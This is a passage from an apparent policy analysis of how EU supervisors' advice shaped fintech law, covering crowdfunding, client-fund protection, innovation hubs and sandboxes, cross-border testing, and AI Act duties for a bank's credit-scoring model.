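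| 6. Apply anti-money-laundering law to all crowdfunding platforms | Included in the 2024 regulation | Adopted |
| 7a. Update group definitions | New banking definitions, 2024 | Partly adopted |
| 7b and 7c. Consider group rules for technology companies | No new framework | Not taken up |
| 8. Cooperate with non-financial authorities | A monitoring tool proposed by the ESAs | Partly adopted |

The advice on crowdfunding matches the final law most closely. The Commission's 2021 anti-money-laundering proposal left out platforms licensed under the EU's crowdfunding regulation, which already required some checks on the businesses raising money. The ESAs replied that these checks might not be enough and asked the Commission to reconsider the exclusion as a priority. The Parliament and the Council included the licensed platforms in the final regulation, which applies from July 2027. The EBA had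 made the same point before 2022, so the joint report was not the only source of the idea.

The Commission proposed a directive on distance marketing in May 2022, a little over three months after receiving the report. It had begun its review well before the ESAs reported, so the timing is weak evidence of their influence. Since June 2026, firms that sell financial services online have had to explain them adequately and let customers using a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person. The directive did not provide the consistent rules on bundled products across banking, insurance and investment law that the ESAs had also wanted.

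The new banking definitions make it harder for a group to avoid consolidation through its corporate structure and address the problem that the Wirecard case revealed. The Commission had proposed them in October 2021, and the ESAs merely welcomed them. A group without a bank, like the marketplace in the example, is still not covered.

No wider framework for such groups followed. The Commission had said in 2020 that it would review whether FICOD was broad enough, but by mid-2022 it had not proposed changing the directive's scope. The Commission had no duty to answer the ESAs point by point, so its reasons are hard to establish. BigTechs' small presence in EU finance probably made the matter seem less urgent.

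The ESAs looked at that presence again in a stocktake published in February 2024. BigTech subsidiaries with EU licences mainly offered payments, electronic money and insurance, and a few offered banking. The ESAs found none providing securities services. They proposed a tool for mapping these companies through EFIF. It would help supervisors see a group's financial activities but give them no new powers over its parent company.

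The Commission addressed the cross-border problem in other ways. In 2023 it proposed that investment firms report annually on their business in other member states, and in December 2025 it proposed that ESMA directly supervise crypto-asset service providers. The annual reports would give host supervisors more information about activity in their markets, and direct supervision by ESMA would reduce disputes about which authority is in charge. Neither proposal would clarify when a bank's or an insurer's app counts as doing business abroad.

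Platforms acquired one new responsibility that was not among the ESAs' main proposals. In November 2025 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on payments legislation under which online platforms can be liable for some fraud losses if they know about fraudulent content and fail to remove it.

### Lending and client funds

The EBA's separate advice, *Report on response to the non-bank lending request from the CfA*, was narrower and dealt with lenders such as peer-to-peer platforms and companies that let shoppers buy now and pay later. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *EBA Warns About Non-Bank Lenders, Recommends Regulatory Changes* that national rules for these lenders differed widely. The EBA found that such lending was still limited compared with bank credit, but it proposed changes covering supervision, consumer protection, money laundering and risks to the wider financial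 system.

A new consumer credit directive, which has applied since November 2026, addresses some of these concerns. It covers many buy-now-pay-later loans and requires member states to register and supervise non-bank lenders. But the Commission proposed it in June 2021, before the EBA reported. The directive also sets no EU capital requirements for these lenders.

The law matched the advice on client funds more closely. Payment firms often keep their customers' money in one pooled account at a bank. If the bank fails, the deposit guarantee scheme must decide whether to protect those customers or treat the payment firm as the depositor, in which case the customers may get nothing. The law firm Freshfields (2021) explained that some countries protected such funds and others did not. The EBA recommended protection in every member state.

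The EBA wrote its opinion to inform a reform that the Commission was planning for late 2021 but did not propose until April 2023. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to EC consultation on DGSD* (2023) welcomed the coverage of client funds and the option to pay either the customers or the firm. Directive (EU) 2026/804 has now introduced a dedicated regime for deposits of client funds, which the law firm Linklaters describes in *EU DGSD reform brings more bank-style protection for client funds*.

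Deposit guarantee schemes still need to know whose money is in a pooled account. In July 2026 the EBA opened a consultation on this, the *Consultation Paper on DGS Payouts of Client Funds Deposits* (2026). The draft standards are meant to ensure that schemes receive the data they need to identify and reimburse each client, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on rules to further improve depositor protection under DGSD3*.

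## How were firms to learn how the rules apply to new technology, including AI?

A firm with a new product needs to know which existing rules apply to it and whether it needs a licence. Two of the Commission's tasks were meant to help firms find out. In 2018 it asked the ESAs to study innovation hubs and regulatory sandboxes, and in 2020 it said it would invite them and the ECB to explore guidance on AI in finance. The first task led to a lasting network of supervisors and a procedure for cross-border tests, though no firm had used the procedure by the end of 2023. The second led to separate texts for banking, insurance and investment services, but only the one on investment services appeared by the Commission's target date of 2024.

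### A query and a test

The ESAs compared the national schemes in their joint report of January 2019. At the time, 21 member states had innovation hubs and five had sandboxes, according to ESMA's announcement of the report. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU, also had hubs. The ESAs drew up best practices to make the schemes more consistent, show what supervisors had learned from them, and help financial supervisors cooperate with other authorities, such as those for data protection.

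By October 2023 there were 41 innovation hubs, with at least one in every EEA country, and 14 sandboxes in 12 countries, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Update on the functioning of innovation facilitators* (2023). Most of the sandboxes opened in 2020 and 2021, after the ESAs' report on best practices, but the timing alone does not show that the report led to any of them.

One company approached its national hub about a system that used biometrics to identify new customers online. A hub often starts by asking the firm to describe its business model on a form. Its staff then check whether the question falls within the supervisor's powers and consult the colleagues who handle licensing and inspections. A biometric system might also concern the data protection authority. Most hubs take between a few days and three weeks, on average, to answer. One supervisor aims to answer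 simple questions in 14 days, difficult ones in 28 and very complex ones in 90.

The answer is usually non-binding. Afterwards the firm can apply for a licence, change its business model or continue the discussion. The biometrics company applied to a sandbox. Some firms expect more than a hub can offer. One wanted to run a trading venue for blockchain-based securities but lacked the necessary money, technology and legal expertise. It asked for many meetings and seemed to treat the staff as its own legal advisers, and the supervisor concluded that the case had taken more resources than it was worth. Asking can also be risky for a firm that already operates in a legal grey area, because the supervisor may conclude that its business breaks the rules.

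A sandbox test has four phases. First, the firm applies, and the supervisor checks that it meets the entry criteria. They then agree on a plan with goals, limits and safeguards. In the biometrics case, the plan might let the company enrol a few hundred real customers, provided they know they are taking part in a test. Testing most often lasts three to five months, although tests of a year or more are also common. The supervisor can stop the test if the firm breaks the plan. In the last phase, the firm evaluates the results and either drops the product or continues outside the sandbox.

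EU law applies throughout the test, so the company must still follow the rules on money laundering and data protection. It gains the supervisor's close attention, a better understanding of the rules and sometimes a faster licence. Supervisors also learn from the tests, and one issued guidelines on peer-to-peer insurance as a result.

Some firms and supervisors wanted more freedom than this. One authority closed its sandbox after two years, partly because EU law gave it no clear basis for treating the participants differently from other firms. Another country dropped its sandbox because the name had raised false expectations. A third of the authorities with sandboxes reported fewer applicants between 2018 and 2022, while most hubs received more enquiries.

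It is hard to tell how well the hubs and sandboxes work. Supervisors gave 85% of their own hubs a positive or very positive assessment, but only 20% of hubs used any indicators, and none of the sandboxes had specific measures of success. The European Supervisory Authorities acknowledged that few supervisors collected feedback from participants, and that the findings therefore mainly reflected the supervisors' own views.

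### The European network

In 2019 the ESAs suggested that either they write joint guidance on cooperation between the national schemes or the EU set up a network to connect them. Within months, the Commission and the ESAs launched the network as the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF), as FF News' *Financial technology* reported. The EBA's *Cross sectoral work* documents the ESAs' influence, tracing the forum's creation to the need for coordination they had identified in their report.

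The ESAs chair EFIF through the Joint Committee. Its members include representatives of every hub and sandbox run by financial supervisors in the EEA, according to ESMA's *ESAs recommend steps to improve activities of innovation facilitators* (2023). Members exchange experience and try to reach common views on new products, but firms still get their licences from the competent authority, not the forum. Supervisors told the ESAs that EFIF had improved knowledge sharing, though some wanted more in-person meetings and more detailed discussion of individual cases.

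The Commission had also promised its own report on best practices for sandboxes by early 2019. It is unclear whether the Commission published one. In 2023 the ESAs instead referred supervisors to a chapter on sandboxes in the Commission's general handbook for policymaking. That guidance was not specific to finance and did not fully suit financial sandboxes. It suggested considering whether to relax or suspend rules temporarily, but a national supervisor cannot do this with EU law unless the law itself allows it.

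### Cross-border tests that nobody used

EFIF adopted the procedure for cross-border tests in 2021, the year set in the Commission's 2020 strategy. The Commission had also promised an EU digital finance platform, which it opened in April 2022.

The European Commission's *Cross-border testing* describes two kinds of request that firms can make. In the first, a firm tests its product in sandboxes in two or more member states. The biometrics company could, for example, ask to run tests in Austria and Spain, which both have sandboxes. In the second, the firm tests in one country while supervisors from other countries observe. This would suit a company that wanted to test in Austria and later expand to Germany, which had a hub but no sandbox in 2023. In both cases, the firm expresses its interest on a standard form.

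By December 2023 no firm had taken part in a cross-border test. The European Supervisory Authorities thought the EU's "passport", which lets many licensed firms serve other member states, might be part of the reason, since a firm with a passport may gain little from a second test. This explanation is plausible, but it does not cover start-ups without a licence or activities that have no passport. Another possible reason is that a cross-border test brings in more supervisors without relaxing any rules.

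EFIF's members disagreed about what to do next. Those who wanted to keep supporting cross-border tests suggested better publicity, a competition for places and a proper analysis of costs and benefits. The ESAs recommended first working with the Commission and EFIF to find out why firms were not interested.

Besides handling requests for tests, the platform has a map of European fintech firms and, as the European Commission explains, helps firms find the right national authority and its licensing requirements. The Commission also added a Data Hub to provide synthetic supervisory data, artificial records that firms can use to test products or train AI models. These data could be more useful to a small company than a cross-border test, since small companies rarely have access to realistic financial data.

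In 2023, the ESAs also recommended that national supervisors collect feedback from firms, evaluate their schemes continuously and give participants access to other relevant authorities. They wanted EFIF to have a formal process for telling the EU's legislators about obstacles firms encountered. They also asked the Commission to reconsider the EU's whole strategy for hubs and sandboxes, including whether supervisors should be able to grant temporary, controlled waivers from EU law.

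### Should the EU have its own sandbox?

Pierrat and Van Roosebeke of cep, a German think tank, had argued against EU-level sandboxes in a 2019 commentary on the Commission's plan. They wrote that a supervisor that admits some firms and rejects others may distort competition, and that experimental rules may expose consumers and the financial system to greater risk. They preferred hubs, which they considered neutral and open to everyone. But they acknowledged that British sandboxes had attracted many fintech firms, and that an EU sandbox might make the EU more attractive after Brexit, depending on how much access British firms kept to European markets.

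Their point about competition has some force even when a sandbox waives no rules, because participants get a supervisor's time and more visibility, which can help them raise money. But some hubs are selective too, and accept only projects that are sufficiently innovative or mature. The evidence on consumer risk is more reassuring. Supervisors reported that no specific risks had materialised in their sandboxes, and every sandbox in the 2023 review had measures to protect consumers. But the tests were small, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a product spread across the market.

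The ESAs argued cautiously for an EU scheme. Some national sandboxes admit only firms that already have a licence, which can rule out a cross-border test, and an EU scheme could avoid such restrictions. Common rules could also stop member states from competing for firms by offering looser conditions. But the scheme would need its own staff and a central coordinator, and the ESAs wanted a detailed analysis before anyone committed to it. The case for a larger scheme was weak in 2023 because nobody had used the existing procedure.

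The EU has meanwhile experimented in narrower fields. The DLT Pilot Regime, a 2022 regulation, allows companies to trade and settle blockchain-based securities with exemptions from some securities rules. The legislators decided which rules could be relaxed, so national supervisors did not need their own power to waive them. The Commission also runs a blockchain sandbox, meant to support 20 projects a year from 2023 to 2026, in which companies and public bodies discuss legal questions with regulators.

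### Guidance on AI

Complaints from several groups led to the AI task. In the consultation before the 2020 strategy, financial firms said it was unclear how EU rules affected AI, according to the European Commission. Customers feared bias and exploitative profiling, and found it hard to contest decisions they did not understand. Supervisors said they lacked expertise and were unsure how to apply requirements such as explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a model's output.

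The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. The main guidance for finance then came from the authorities separately:

- ESMA issued a statement in May 2024 on AI in investment services for retail clients. It reminded firms that they must act in their clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. The statement also covered staff who use public chatbots without their employer's approval.
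- EIOPA published an opinion in August 2025 on how insurers should govern AI. It dealt with uses that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, and explained what existing insurance law implies for data quality, record-keeping, fairness, explainability and human oversight. The expectations rise with the risk of the use.
- The EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

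The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025 to its guide for banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models.

EIOPA's opinion comes closest to what the Commission described in 2020, because it sets out what supervisors should expect of firms across a wide range of uses. ESMA covered a narrower field, and the EBA mostly reassured banks that the two sets of rules were compatible. None of these texts covers all three sectors, so a group that sells loans, insurance and investment funds has to work out for itself whether "explainable" means the same thing in each business. The ESAs' joint statement of July 2026 covers cyber risk from frontier AI and does not address this question.

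In June 2024 the Commission sought evidence again, through a consultation on AI in finance. It asked firms how they used AI, what prevented them from using it and what help they needed with the AI Act. Some of the questions resembled those of 2020, which suggests that the Commission did not yet consider the matter settled. By then the legislators had written special provisions for financial firms into the Act. The ESAs' guidance came too late to shape those provisions, so EIOPA and the EBA fitted their work around the Act.

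### A bank's credit-scoring system

A bank that builds an AI model to decide on personal loans has to apply several of these laws together. In this example, the model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will default. The bank approves applicants with a probability below 3%, rejects those above 8% and sends the rest to its staff.

| Law or guidance | Main requirements for the bank | Applies from |
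|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Protect people from significant decisions made solely by automated means; allow human review | May 2018 |
| EBA guidelines on lending | Understand the model, check its data, look for bias and let staff override it | June 2021 |
| Consumer credit directive | Explain an automated assessment and review it on request; use no health or social network data | November 2026 |
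| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Manage risks to people's rights, document and test the system, and ensure human oversight | December 2027, under the postponement agreed in May 2026 |

The AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not models for lending to companies or models that only detect fraud. Because the bank built the model itself, it has the duties of both a provider, which designs and documents the system, and a deployer, which uses it. If it had bought the model, the seller would have most of the design duties. In either case, the bank must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

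These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that firms would rely on were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the bank in late 2026 must follow the first three sets of rules in the table and has about a year to prepare for the fourth.

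Under the AI Act, a bank can meet some of the duties on quality management, monitoring and record-keeping through the governance that banking law already requires, so it does not need a complete second system of controls. Its financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act too, so the bank should not have to deal with a new authority.

But banking law mainly deals with whether the bank will get its money back, whereas the AI Act also deals with what happens to the applicant. A model could predict defaults accurately and still disadvantage people from one ethnic group, for instance because it relies on postcodes. The bank's existing accuracy checks might not reveal this. The EBA's finding that the laws do not contradict each other is useful to the bank, but it does not establish how much unequal treatment is acceptable or how to measure it.

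The bank may even be unsure whether its model counts as AI. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern machine learning. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some simple statistical systems from the Act's definition of AI, but it can still be unclear whether a particular credit model is excluded.

The AI Act gives firms another way to get an answer by requiring every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for infringements during the test, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. This is a firmer assurance than financial sandboxes usually give. The original deadline for the AI sandboxes was also August 2026, but the May agreement gives member states more time. Financial supervisors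 expected to coordinate closely with the authorities in charge of the AI sandboxes, but most had not decided how when the European Supervisory Authorities asked them in 2023.
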